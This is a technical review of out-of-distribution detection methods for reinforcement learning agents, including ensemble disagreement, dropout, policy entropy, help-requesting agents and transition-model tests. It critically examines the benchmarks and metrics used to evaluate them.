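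As the theory predicts, the spread among the bootstrapped heads fell as the agent gained experience, and it was higher in the mirrored grid than in the original at every stage of training. Adding the prior widened this gap. With dropout, the spread sometimes rose during training. It was often higher in the mirrored grid early on, but the order later reversed, so a threshold that worked for one saved version of the agent could fail for another.

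Sedlmeier and colleagues cite Osband's argument that the spread from ordinary dropout does not shrink as data accumulate. They expected concrete dropout to do better because it can adapt its dropout rates to the data, but it did not. The spread also depends on the size of the value, which may partly explain the result, since Q-values in this task rise as the agent learns to reach the goal.

The mirrored grid is also a favourable test, because it activates an input that was zero throughout training, and few real changes to an environment do that. The network receives one map showing the agent, one showing the goal and one showing the walls. The agent often crosses to the right half during training, so its position there is familiar. But the goal is never on the left in training, so the goal map's inputs for those squares are always zero, and the connections leading from them keep their random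 starting weights. In the mirrored grid, one of these inputs is always on.

### From spread to classification

A year later, Sedlmeier and colleagues used this spread to build an out-of-distribution detector called UBOOD. It is a one-class classifier, so it needs examples only of familiar data. After the agent chooses an action, UBOOD flags the state as out-of-distribution if the variance for that action is more than one standard deviation above the training average. It recalculates this threshold as the agent gathers more data.

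They tested it on gradual changes instead of a full swap. On the grid, the agent trained with starting positions in columns 0 to 4 and goals in columns 7 to 11. Each later configuration moved the starting range one column right and the goal range one column left. They also adapted LunarLander, a task in which a simulated rocket must land on a pad. The agent trained with the pad in the upper left, and the test configurations moved it step by step toward the lower right. The agent's observations included the pad's position. They compared ten heads, with or without a prior, to concrete dropout using 40 or 80 passes.

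They measured performance by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) and recall (the detection rate):

| Environment | Bootstrapped heads | Concrete dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.674 to 0.958 | 0.020 to 0.738 |
| LunarLander | up to 0.903 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

The bootstrapped heads' uncertainty scores generally rose as the configuration moved further from training, and higher scores went with lower returns. Dropout showed neither pattern. Between the second and third grid configurations, its uncertainty dropped sharply even though the agent's return fell. Using more forward passes helped somewhat but did not fix the problem. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that dropout may reduce the network's capacity and make its estimates too similar, an explanation they take from work on image classifiers.

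The difference between the methods is large and consistent, but the individual F1 scores are harder to interpret because the experiment labels every step from an altered configuration as OOD. In the first altered grid, four of the five starting columns and four of the five goal columns are the same as in training. If the columns are equally likely, 64% of its episodes start from a layout that training could also have produced. A detector that correctly raised no alarm in those episodes would get a lower F1 score. By the fifth configuration, none of the goal columns overlap with training, so some of the improvement in F1 comes from more accurate labels.

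F1 also depends on the share of OOD steps in the test. If half the steps are OOD, a detector that flags every step scores 0.67, about the same as the lowest bootstrap result. If the agent wanders for longer in unfamiliar layouts and raises the share to 80%, the same detector scores 0.89. The bootstrap score of 0.958 is better than either, but part of the rise across configurations could come from longer episodes.

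Both studies used deterministic environments, so neither tested whether ordinary randomness affects the spread. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes one way to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Each network in an ensemble predicts quantiles of the return distribution instead of only its mean. Disagreement between networks about the same quantile measures epistemic uncertainty, and the width of the distribution averaged across networks measures aleatoric uncertainty.

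### Altered physics and corrupted images

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried the same idea on three standard tasks. They used deep Q-networks for the cart and pole and for Pong. For Pendulum, in which the agent swings a pole upright by applying a continuous torque, they used DDPG, which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. They altered gravity, masses, lengths and forces in the two physical tasks, and added noise, blur or pixelation to the images in Pong. They tested Monte Carlo dropout, DropConnect and full ensembles as detectors, but report no dropout results for Pong.

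The cart-and-pole results below are AUROC values over five trials. The normal settings are a force of 10, gravity of 9.8, a cart mass of 1 and a pole length of 0.5.

| Method | Altered setting | Mean | Worst trial | Best trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Force 2.5 | 0.712 | 0.652 | 0.780 |
| Dropout | Gravity 49 | 0.685 | 0.606 | 0.759 |
| Dropout | Cart mass 3 | 0.701 | 0.685 | 0.719 |
| DropConnect | Force 1 | 0.791 | 0.612 | 0.921 |
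| DropConnect | Gravity 78.4 | 0.824 | 0.693 | 0.992 |
| DropConnect | Pole length 2 | 0.880 | 0.765 | 0.987 |
| DropConnect | Cart mass 9 | 0.781 | 0.696 | 0.887 |
| Ensemble | Gravity 98 | 0.772 | 0.732 | 0.833 |
| Ensemble | Pole length 2 | 0.883 | 0.826 | 0.993 |

The paper's main text ranks the methods by their best trials and puts the ensemble first, with 0.993. But the other four ensemble trials at that pole length scored between 0.826 and 0.870. Taking the best of several trials also favours methods whose scores vary more between trials. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. That adds about 0.15 to DropConnect's score at a force of 1, but only 0.05 to the ensemble's at a gravity of 98. Someone deploying an agent cannot choose the best trial, because that would require examples of the anomaly in advance.

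Pole length 2 is the only setting in the table with results for two methods. DropConnect and the ensemble have almost identical means there, but the ensemble's results vary less between trials. Dropout shares no setting with either method, so its lower scores may be partly due to different changes to the environment.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro created 90 altered versions of the cart-and-pole task, ran the trained agents in them, and tested each detector only on versions where its agent failed. The settings differ between detectors because each detection method had its own agent, and the agents failed in different versions. This procedure suits Haider and colleagues' view that only harmful changes should trigger an alarm, but that view also requires testing whether detectors stay silent on harmless changes. A detector that also raised the alarm at every harmless change would score just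 as well here. Failure probably makes detection easier too, because a falling pole quickly takes the agent into states that a competent agent rarely visits. Some of the detected steps may come after the agent has lost control.

On Pendulum, the scores for DropConnect and the ensemble fell sharply, while those for dropout fell only slightly:

| Method | Altered setting | Mean | Best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
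| Dropout | Gravity 50 | 0.661 | 0.727 |
| Dropout | Pole length 5 | 0.614 | 0.656 |
| Dropout | Pole mass 5 | 0.684 | 0.726 |
| DropConnect | Gravity 50 | 0.586 | 0.602 |
| DropConnect | Pole length 5 | 0.636 | 0.726 |
| DropConnect | Pole mass 5 | 0.596 | 0.715 |
| Ensemble | Pole length 0.1 | 0.602 | 0.619 |
| Ensemble | Pole mass 0.05 | 0.573 | 0.596 |

Gravity here is 50 instead of the normal 10, and the normal length and mass are both 1. Even in dropout's best trial, the spread often exceeded the alarm threshold in the middle of a normal episode. The ensemble was tested on short, light poles and the other methods on long, heavy ones, so we can't tell from the table which method is best. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro suspect that DDPG contributed to the low scores, but they call for more experiments. The task and the learning algorithm changed together, so their results don't show how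 much each affected the scores.

The comparison is fairer in Pong because both remaining methods were evaluated on the same corrupted images. The table gives mean AUROC from the weakest to the strongest corruption tested.

| Corruption | DropConnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.681, 0.744, 0.815 | 0.635, 0.731, 0.825 |
| Impulse noise | 0.691, 0.756, 0.814 | 0.652, 0.759, 0.830 |
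| Motion blur | 0.695, 0.668, 0.665 | 0.897, 0.859, 0.834 |
| Pixelation | 0.589, 0.558 | 0.823, 0.634 |

The ensemble is clearly better than DropConnect at detecting blur and pixelation. The two are close on noise, with DropConnect slightly ahead at the lowest level. The score does not reliably rise with the severity of the change, since stronger noise is easier to detect but stronger blur and pixelation are harder. Perhaps heavy pixelation removes small details such as the ball and leaves a plain image for which the networks happen to give similar values.

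All five ensemble trials on the milder pixelation gave 0.823, and all five on the stronger one gave 0.634. Five separately trained ensembles would be unlikely to match to three decimal places, so these trials were probably repeated runs of a single ensemble. The small variation between Pong trials is therefore weak evidence of how much retraining the agents would change the score.

Building the detector into the agent can also interfere with learning the task. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro report that one of their major difficulties was finding a dropout rate at which agents could still learn the original tasks. A higher rate produces more variation between passes but also makes the value estimates noisier while the agent is learning from them. An ensemble avoids this conflict because each of its networks can train normally.

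### Training on correlated steps

The bootstrap is easiest to justify when data points are independent, since a random resample then resembles a new data set. Resampling the correlated steps of an episode one at a time can greatly overstate how much information the data contain.

Suppose an agent practises on 20 carts for one episode of 500 steps each. The carts' motors differ in strength, which the agent cannot observe, and this makes some measured quantity vary between carts with a standard deviation of 10. The agent has 10,000 data points from only 20 motors, so the true uncertainty in the average is about $10/\sqrt{20} = 2.2$. Resampling single steps would give an estimate of $10/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.1$, because every resample contains hundreds of steps from each cart. Resampling whole episodes would give roughly the right answer, because some resamples leave out some of the motors.

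Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, recommend resampling whole episodes for this reason. They studied how accurately one can estimate a policy's value from recorded data. In Cliff Walking, a small grid task where a wrong step sends the agent over a cliff, they compared the true distribution of the estimation error with the distributions obtained by resampling whole episodes and single transitions. Resampling whole episodes closely reproduced the true distribution, while resampling single transitions gave an irregular and wrong one.

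The error can also make the estimate too cautious. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the width of 95% confidence intervals in a modified version of the same task, using data from the policy being evaluated. With ten episodes, the intervals had an average width of 117 when resampling transitions and 20 when resampling episodes. Those from resampling transitions always contained the true value, while those from resampling episodes contained it only 88% of the time. With 500 episodes, both widths were about 3.2.

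One likely reason for the wide intervals is that a random draw of single steps can leave out most of the few endings in the data, so the estimated agent wanders for a long time with a penalty of 1 per step. Each resampled episode, by contrast, keeps its ending. The gap closes with more data because, in this task, earlier steps add no information about what happens next once the state and action are known. This is not true with the hidden motors, so collecting more steps from the same 20 carts would not close the gap there.

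Neither method can make up for states missing from the data. Kostrikov and Nachum (2020) show in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* that bootstrap intervals are correct given enough data and sufficient coverage of the relevant states and actions, but they note that these conditions often do not hold in practice.

These studies estimate the value of a policy and do not test OOD alarms, but the point about resampling applies to bootstrapped heads. Sedlmeier and colleagues drew their masks separately for each transition, and in their 2020 study each head trained on a given transition with a probability of 0.7 or 1. At 0.7, the chance that a head misses all of ten nearly identical consecutive steps is $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million. At 1, every head trained on every transition. The heads still separated familiar from unfamiliar configurations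 at both settings, so most of their useful disagreement must have come from random starting weights and priors rather than resampling. Their 2019 masks used a probability of 0.2, which raises the chance of missing all ten steps to 11%. Masks that cover whole episodes would be the natural way to apply Hao and colleagues' advice, but neither of Sedlmeier and colleagues' studies tried them.

### Uncertainty that travels between states

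In reinforcement learning, "bootstrapping" also has an unrelated meaning, which is training a value estimate on a target that contains another value estimate. Q-learning does this, so any error in the next state's estimated value becomes part of the target.

Zanger and colleagues use a chain of states to show how disagreement spreads backward from an untried action. The recorded data contain only action $a$, but the policy under evaluation takes action $b$ in the third state, so separately trained estimates of $b$'s value there disagree. The second state's value estimate depends on the third's, and the first's depends on the second's. With a discount factor of 0.7, a spread of 10 in the third state becomes 7 in the second and 4.9 in the first, even though the data fully cover the steps between them. With a discount factor of 0.99, about 60% of the spread would remain 50 steps earlier.

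A high spread can therefore mean that the current state is unfamiliar, or that it is familiar but the agent's plan leads to unfamiliar states. In the second case, an operator may welcome the early warning, but a test that labels the current state as in-distribution would count it as a false alarm.

Zanger and colleagues tested whether this kind of uncertainty is useful for decisions. Their agents learned from recordings of an expert that reliably failed at some tasks, such as opening doors on the north wall of a grid. Before each episode, an agent could reject the tasks whose values it was least sure about. On the largest grids, rejecting tasks at random gave an average return of 3.39. Using ensembles of 3, 15 and 35 networks with random priors to measure uncertainty gave 4.64, 6.09 and 6.53. A detector that measured only the novelty of the starting situation gave 2.25, worse than random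 rejection, because the starting situations were mostly familiar.

They also propose a substitute for the ensemble that needs less compute. It trains one network to reproduce a fixed random value function, using the same transitions and the same kind of targets as the agent. The remaining error shows where the data do not determine a value. In very wide networks, the expected error exactly matches the ensemble variance. On the largest grids, the method scored 6.72. These results all concern gaps in the training data in an otherwise unchanged environment, so they do not show how the methods would respond to a faulty sensor or altered gravity.

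Targets that depend on other estimates also cause trouble for random priors. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, show that when a prior $g$ is part of the Q-value, the trainable part effectively learns from an altered reward:

$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\, g(s',a') - g(s,a)$$

With a reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99, and priors of 3 in the current state and −2 in the next, the trainable part learns as though the reward were −3.98. Because the prior is random, this change acts as noise in the reward, and each update passes it on to earlier states. The proposed remedy uses separate networks for estimating the ordinary value, cancelling the prior in visited states, and passing the remaining uncertainty to earlier states.

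Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested this on a task where the agent must swing the pole up from below the cart. They labelled states as familiar or unfamiliar by how often a fixed policy visited them. Separating the signals improved the AUROC of the Q-value spread and made the spread follow the actual error in the value estimates more closely. In a simpler curve-fitting test, a ten-network ensemble and a standard random prior both became too confident in the gaps between clusters of data, but a prior that varied more quickly with the input stayed uncertain there. So the prior, which designers must choose before training, partly determines what the detector counts as far from the data.

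### Training critics to disagree

Much recent work uses disagreement to guide exploration or to avoid poorly supported actions when learning from recorded data. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha et al., 2025) uses it to decide whether a robot policy is ready for deployment. The method trains an ensemble of critics to disagree in unfamiliar conditions, rather than relying on disagreement to arise on its own. On normal simulated data, each critic learns to match its target as usual. On data from a simulator with altered physics, an extra loss term penalises each critic for matching its target.

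In one experiment, the researchers increased the mass of a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. Their critics had low variance for familiar masses and high variance for unfamiliar ones, and this continued as they expanded the range of masses used in training. Four existing ensemble methods did less well. EDAC and DARL separated familiar from unfamiliar masses only at some stages of training, and PBRL and RORL failed to separate them. The success of ensembles on the gridworld therefore does not show that an ordinary value ensemble will detect unfamiliar conditions in larger control tasks.

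They then applied the method to a real four-legged robot, ANYmal-D. A safe existing policy first collected ten runs on the robot. Critics trained in simulation with the robot's added mass varied by up to 1 kg in either direction had a variance above the threshold on those runs. After further training with variations of up to 3 kg, the variance fell below an updated threshold. The new policy then completed 60-second trials on concrete, carpet and a smooth coated floor, including with a 3 kg load. These trials do not show that the rejected policy would have failed. The method also checks a batch of data before deployment, which is easier than raising an alarm at a single step.

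The extra loss term trains each critic to miss its own target, but does not directly train the critics to differ from one another. If they all miss in the same direction, the variance stays low. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that critics could converge on the same biased estimate, and conclude from their analysis that low variance is necessary but not sufficient for calling an environment familiar. Designers must also choose which physical parameters to alter, one at a time, so the method builds in some assumptions about what might change.

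Even a good ensemble needs a new disagreement threshold for each task, because the size of the disagreement depends on the task. *UNIQ* (2026), a method for learning from recorded data, rescales ensemble disagreement for this reason. A standard deviation of 5 could be alarming when returns range from 0 to 10 but negligible when they run into the thousands.

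## The spread of action probabilities as an alarm

Measuring disagreement among value estimates usually means changing the network before training. Many agents, however, already have a policy network that outputs a probability for every action, and a monitor can measure how spread out those probabilities are without changing anything. The usual measure is policy entropy:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

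Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability. With $n$ actions, it is highest, at $\ln n$, when all are equally likely, so dividing by $\ln n$ scales it to between 0 and 1. For example, a confident policy with four actions might give one a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The likely action contributes $0.97 \times 0.0305 = 0.030$ and each of the others contributes $0.01 \times 4.605 = 0.046$, so the entropy before scaling is 0.17.

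| Action probabilities | Entropy | Entropy divided by $\ln 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 1 |

### New levels of a platform game

*Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues, 2020) introduced PEOC, a detector based on the entropy of the agent's action probabilities. The researchers reasoned that a good policy usually doesn't act at random, so training should lower entropy in the states the agent practises on. If entropy stays higher in other states, a threshold on it will separate familiar states from unfamiliar ones.

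They tested the idea on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. A generator can always build new levels. The agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that makes small adjustments to the action probabilities. Each agent trained on only four levels, for 2.5 million steps. The researchers kept only the eight of 40 agents that learned to collect the coin reliably. They counted states from an agent's own four levels as familiar and states from newly generated levels as OOD.

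For comparison, they fitted three outside detectors to recordings of the familiar states. One was an autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild its inputs and should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The other two, SO-GAAL and MO-GAAL, learn to tell recorded data from artificial outliers. The table gives the median AUROC over the eight agents.

| Detector | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the policy after its first update | 0.74 |
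| SO-GAAL | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 |
| MO-GAAL | 0.65 |
| Entropy of the fully trained policy | 0.63 |

The best result came from the policy after the first of 150 updates, which used only about 17,000 steps of experience. The entropy of the finished agents, the ones anybody would deploy, gave the lowest median and varied widely, from 0.52 to 0.76. Even a score of 0.74 means that the detector ranks about a quarter of the pairs the wrong way round, although Sedlmeier and colleagues call it reliable.

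Entropy fell during training, as predicted, but the separation between familiar and new levels got worse, which the hypothesis doesn't explain. The early policy's success at separating them must come from something other than long practice on the familiar levels. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network's first layers at first represent general features of the images and later concentrate on whatever helps the agent score, which may be less useful for recognising a new level. The trained agents may also have been confident on new levels because they knew how to play them. The AUROC counts that confidence as a detection failure, and the researchers leave open how to separate new states that the agent can handle from those it can't.

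A developer could save the early policy and run it alongside the finished agent. But the score would lose much of its appeal, because it would come from a second network that does not select the agent's actions.

### When entropy measures something else

High entropy can mean that several actions are equally good. If the goal on an open grid is three squares up and three to the right, moving up and moving right are both optimal. An agent that knows the grid perfectly may split its probability between them, as in the second row of the first table. In an unfamiliar corridor that resembles a familiar one, the same agent may have a single strong preference. The familiar state then gets the higher anomaly score.

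Training can also keep entropy high on purpose. PPO's loss often includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying somewhat random so that it keeps exploring. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) gives the weight of this bonus as 0.01 in a standard implementation for Atari games. An idealised case shows its effect. If the Q-values are fixed and the bonus has weight $\beta$, the best policy is

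$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\beta}}$$

Suppose two agents both value one action 1 higher than another, but differ in $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the better action gets probability 0.73 and the entropy is 0.58. With $\beta = 0.2$, it gets 0.993 and the entropy is 0.04. An entropy threshold that suits one agent is therefore useless for the other, even though they value the actions identically. The entropy bonus also applies only to states the agent visits in training, where entropy must be low for PEOC to work.

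The opposite error, low entropy in an unfamiliar state, is more dangerous because it raises no alarm. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied classifiers built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. These networks are piecewise linear, so far enough from the data in almost any direction, they behave like a single linear function. The gaps between the logits then keep growing, and the softmax approaches certainty. If two actions' logits differ by 1 and are proportional to the input, the policy gives the action with the larger logit a probability of 0.73. If the input were ten times larger, as a badly faulty sensor might make it, the gap would be 10, the probability 0.99995 and the entropy about 0.0005.

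This argument applies to any policy network with the same structure, but not to every agent. Pixels have a limited range, so an image can't move arbitrarily far from the training data. PPO's standard network for low-dimensional tasks uses tanh units, which level off at extreme inputs, so its output levels off too, though it may still strongly favor one action.

### Agents with constant entropy or none

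Some agents don't produce action probabilities. A deep Q-network takes the action with the highest estimated value, and TD3, a method for continuous control, outputs a single action. Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors on these two kinds of agent, and none of the detectors uses action probabilities. A softmax could convert Q-values into probabilities, but their entropy would depend on how sharply the softmax was set to respond to differences in value.

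Robots often need continuous actions, such as a torque or a change of position. A PPO policy for such a task usually outputs the mean $\mu(s)$ of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, from which it draws the action. The negative log-density of an action is

$$-\ln \pi(a \mid s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(a-\mu(s))^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where the $\pi$ on the right is the number 3.14. Entropy is the average of this quantity over the actions the policy might draw. The squared distance from the mean averages $\sigma^2$, so the last term averages ½, and

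$$H(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$$

The entropy doesn't depend on the mean, and in the standard implementation that the ICLR Blog Track article describes, $\sigma$ doesn't depend on the state. It is a separate trainable parameter for each component of the action. Its logarithm starts at 0, so $\sigma$ starts at 1 and each component starts with an entropy of 1.42. Training may change the entropy, but once training ends it is the same whether the input is a normal state, a broken sensor or random noise. Every comparison between a normal and an anomalous step is therefore a tie, which makes the AUROC exactly 0.5.

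The remedy is to have the network output $\sigma$ as well, as some algorithms do. The article cites an experiment in which the two designs performed about equally well. But the score then requires a change to the network, which designers may have reasons to avoid. Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *InsertAnything*, trained a robot in simulation to push pegs into holes with as little as 0.02 mm of clearance, and they report that state-independent standard deviations helped stabilise learning. A state-dependent $\sigma$ may also reflect how much precision the task requires rather than how familiar the state is. Such a robot could vary its path widely in open space without harm but must be precise at the hole, so its entropy might be highest in the easiest and most familiar part of the task.

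Ma and colleagues' robot uses only the mean action once deployed, and the documentation of Stable-Baselines3, a widely used software library, recommends deterministic behaviour for continuous control. An entropy monitor is still possible in such cases, because the network can compute an action distribution even if the robot does not sample from it. Robot policies that choose among discrete action tokens also have probabilities that vary with the input.

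### A classifier baseline in a sequential problem

Three of PEOC's four authors were among those who criticised this line of work two years later. In *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022) compare PEOC to the simplest OOD detector for classifiers, which uses the entropy of the predicted classes. They argue that PEOC treats reinforcement learning merely as a source of data and ignores the order in which observations arrive. They also object to testing it on newly generated levels, because these contain different objects, colours and textures, which an ordinary vision model could probably recognise.

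For a policy that has no memory and sees one frame at a time, shuffling the frames of an episode does not change the entropy for any frame. The shuffled episode has the same set of scores and the same average, so neither can reveal that the order changed. This objection applies less to a policy that has a memory or receives several recent frames at once.

Müller and colleagues describe a related conflict between generalisation and detection. Developers often train agents to ignore details irrelevant to the task, which helps the agents cope with new surroundings. But a car trained only to drive on a highway might then ignore signs of a forest fire beside the road. Entropy depends on what the policy network keeps from its input, so details the network has learned to discard can't affect it.

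The best reply is that entropy takes almost no extra computation and measures the decision itself. It requires only a few clean runs to set a threshold, with no recordings to fit a second model. A new background doesn't raise entropy if the agent's choice stays as clear as before, which suits Haider and colleagues' focus on harmful changes. Müller and colleagues themselves allow that an agent's uncertainty over its actions might make a dedicated detector unnecessary. The reply depends on the agent being uncertain when it is about to go wrong, which later researchers tested by letting agents ask for help.

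### Asking for help

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it and competently finished the level. They seemed to have learned to move right rather than to collect the coin.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave such an agent a helper, a second agent trained with randomly placed coins. Whenever the first agent's uncertainty crossed a threshold, the helper chose the action for that step. They measured uncertainty by entropy and by four similar scores, such as the highest action probability, and ran each version on 1,000 levels. The agent collected more coins with each of the five scores than it did alone, with no significant difference among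 the scores. However, it did clearly worse with every score than when it asked for help equally often at random moments.

The agent rarely asked for help when it met the misplaced coin. It asked most often at the far right wall, where the coin used to be, after it had made its mistake. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked better because they brought in the helper earlier. Since the return also depends on when help arrives in the episode, doing worse than random requests doesn't mean that entropy ranks states worse than chance.

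The thresholds do give a rough idea of how well the scores rank OOD steps above training steps, though. Trinh and colleagues set them from the training levels, and a threshold that would trigger a request for help on 20% of training steps triggered one on about 20% of steps in the altered levels. The same held at other percentages. If every step in an altered level counts as OOD, the detection rate roughly equals the false-positive rate at every threshold, which implies an AUROC near 0.5. A high AUROC was unlikely because most of an altered level looks like training. The helper's actions also affected which states the agent visited.

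To see how much the requests for help could be improved, they trained separate policies on the altered levels to decide when to call the helper. These did far better than random requests, and their behaviour suggests why the agent didn't ask for help at the coin. A policy that received the game image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. One that received only the first agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. The features apparently contained little or nothing about the coin. If so, no threshold on the agent's entropy could have made it ask there. The result fits Sedlmeier and colleagues' suspicion that training discards information a detector would need.

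Scores that take little compute did better in a larger comparison. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested 19 tasks, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. They subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward for each step of help and averaged the results over different penalty sizes. Scores computed from the agent's logits, including entropy, clearly beat Deep SVDD, a separately trained OOD detector, in 10 of the 19 tasks. But no method came first in more than three tasks, and asking at random, at a rate tuned beforehand, was again among the strongest. The comparison with Deep SVDD pools five scores, so it does not show how much entropy contributed.

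*Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) used entropy during training. When the agent's normalised entropy exceeded a threshold, the agent asked a vision-language model (which takes images and text as input) for an action, carried it out and learned to imitate it. Across six tasks, it did so on 1.2% to 13.3% of training steps, mostly early on. Reusing stored answers for repeated states also reduced the number of queries.

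In a card-matching task, the trained agent reached a perfect return of 1 without further help, while ordinary PPO stayed near 0 and the vision-language model alone scored 0. In a task with a lava obstacle, the guided agent scored 0.69, worse than PPO's 0.95. The main comparisons include agents that never ask for help and agents that ask at every step, but not one that asks as often as the guided agent at random times, so they don't isolate the benefit of using entropy to decide when to ask.

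Bonetta and colleagues acknowledge that high entropy can reflect several good actions rather than uncertainty, and warn that policies can become more confident without performing better. If the vision-language model gives a plausible but wrong answer, imitating it raises the probability of the wrong action and lowers the entropy, which makes the agent less likely to ask for help in similar states.

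## Changed dynamics behind familiar states

Entropy, ensemble variance and learned confidence heads are usually computed from the agent's current observation. Some also use the action, but the policy chooses that action from the same observation. The observation can be enough to detect a corrupted image or a goal on the wrong side of a grid. A change in dynamics is harder to detect because it alters what happens after the current state rather than the state itself.

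### A motor that becomes 10% stronger

The motor normally pushes with a force of 10, the cart has a mass of 1 and the pole 0.1, and each step lasts 0.02 seconds. If the cart starts at rest in the middle of the track with the pole upright, the standard equations give it a velocity of 0.195 after one push to the right. If the motor becomes 10% stronger, the velocity is 0.215.

Before the push, the state is the same with either motor and the network's weights are fixed, so any score computed from that state is also the same. One step later, the network receives a velocity of 0.215 instead of 0.195, but the cart passed through both velocities many times in training. Only the change from rest to 0.215 in a single push is unfamiliar, and a score computed from one state cannot reflect that change.

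The same argument applies to a whole episode. The motor can affect the scores only by changing how often the agent visits each state. If those frequencies stay the same, normal and anomalous scores have the same distribution, and the AUROC is 0.5 however good the score is. Suppose the stronger motor leads to new states on 10% of steps and leaves the rest distributed as before. A perfect novelty score then ranks the new states above normal ones in every comparison and the remaining states above normal ones in half of comparisons, which gives an AUROC of $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$.

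A competent agent makes detection harder by correcting for the change. If each push in a pole-balancing task overshoots a little, the agent pushes back slightly sooner and the pole stays up. The swings get a bit wider, so the visited states shift only slightly. A large shift may come only when the agent is already losing control. When the environment is fully deterministic and the policy is fixed, *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) treats even a few new states as a sign that the dynamics have probably changed. If transitions are partly random, a new state may occur by chance even when the dynamics are the same.

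The argument does not cover agents whose input includes recent history. If the observation contains the previous velocity and the last push, a single input holds the whole sequence of rest, push and 0.215, and may be unfamiliar.

It also does not cover scores that use the next state. *DeepADMR* (2023), a detector for wireless networks whose devices relay one another's messages, monitors a trained critic's temporal-difference error while the agent runs. That error depends on the reward and the next state, so it can react to changed dynamics in a familiar state. On the cart, however, the reward is 1 with either motor, and a critic would probably value velocities of 0.195 and 0.215 almost equally, so the error would barely change.

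### The benchmark behind the objection

Gardille and Ahmad write that confidence scores for agents need a particular training procedure and are not robust enough to detect anomalous dynamics "because of spurious correlations in data". They cite the 2021 benchmark by Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro for support.

The benchmark supports the first point, since Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro struggled to find a dropout rate at which agents could still learn. It supports the second less strongly. They concluded that their three methods were successful overall, despite poor results on Pendulum, and their conclusions do not mention spurious correlations.

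Gardille and Ahmad do not explain the phrase. It may mean that a network learns, for example, that a slight lean correlates with a long episode. That correlation depends on the training motor, but the network would still rely on it after the motor changed. If so, their objection is close to the familiar-state argument.

The benchmark could not have tested that argument properly because its physical changes are too large. Even the mildest ones halve or double a quantity. For example, the normal force is 10, and the closest altered values are 5 and 20. All the tested changes made the agent fail, and changes that do so probably drive it quickly into unfamiliar states, where a confidence score can work.

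In one of the benchmark's plots, an apparent counterexample, the ensemble's spread exceeded the alarm threshold from the first few steps when the pole's length was 2 instead of 0.5. The length cannot have affected the spread at the first step, because the starting state comes from the same narrow range whatever the pole's length. Either that episode happened to start in a state with a high spread, or the longer pole produced unusual states within a few steps. The plot shows only one altered episode, which is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

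### An emergency braking test

Gardille and Ahmad propose an outside detector instead. They train a transition model on normal driving and record its error $D_t$, the predicted state minus the actual one. Under normal conditions the errors should average zero, while changed dynamics should bias them in one direction. To test for a bias, they average the errors over $T$ steps and compute

$$\tau = \frac{\bar D}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{T}}$$

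where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. If the standard deviation is 0.5 and the bias is 0.2, a single step reveals nothing. After 50 steps $\tau$ is 2.8, which would be unlikely without a bias. Because errors are naturally larger in some situations than others, they also train a second model to predict the standard deviation from the state and action. This made the test more sensitive to subtle changes.

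One test of the method used CARLA, a driving simulator, and an agent that had to brake for an obstacle. The agent received its speed and a distance that another network estimated from camera images. It sometimes hit the obstacle under each of two changes. The detector's AUROC was 0.82 when the car's acceleration was raised by 10% and 0.93 in heavy rain at sunset, which made the vision network overestimate the distance.

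The tests became significant only after about 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, or five seconds in total. A car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres in that time, which is too far for many emergency stops. The tests also treat successive errors as independent, which may overstate the evidence.

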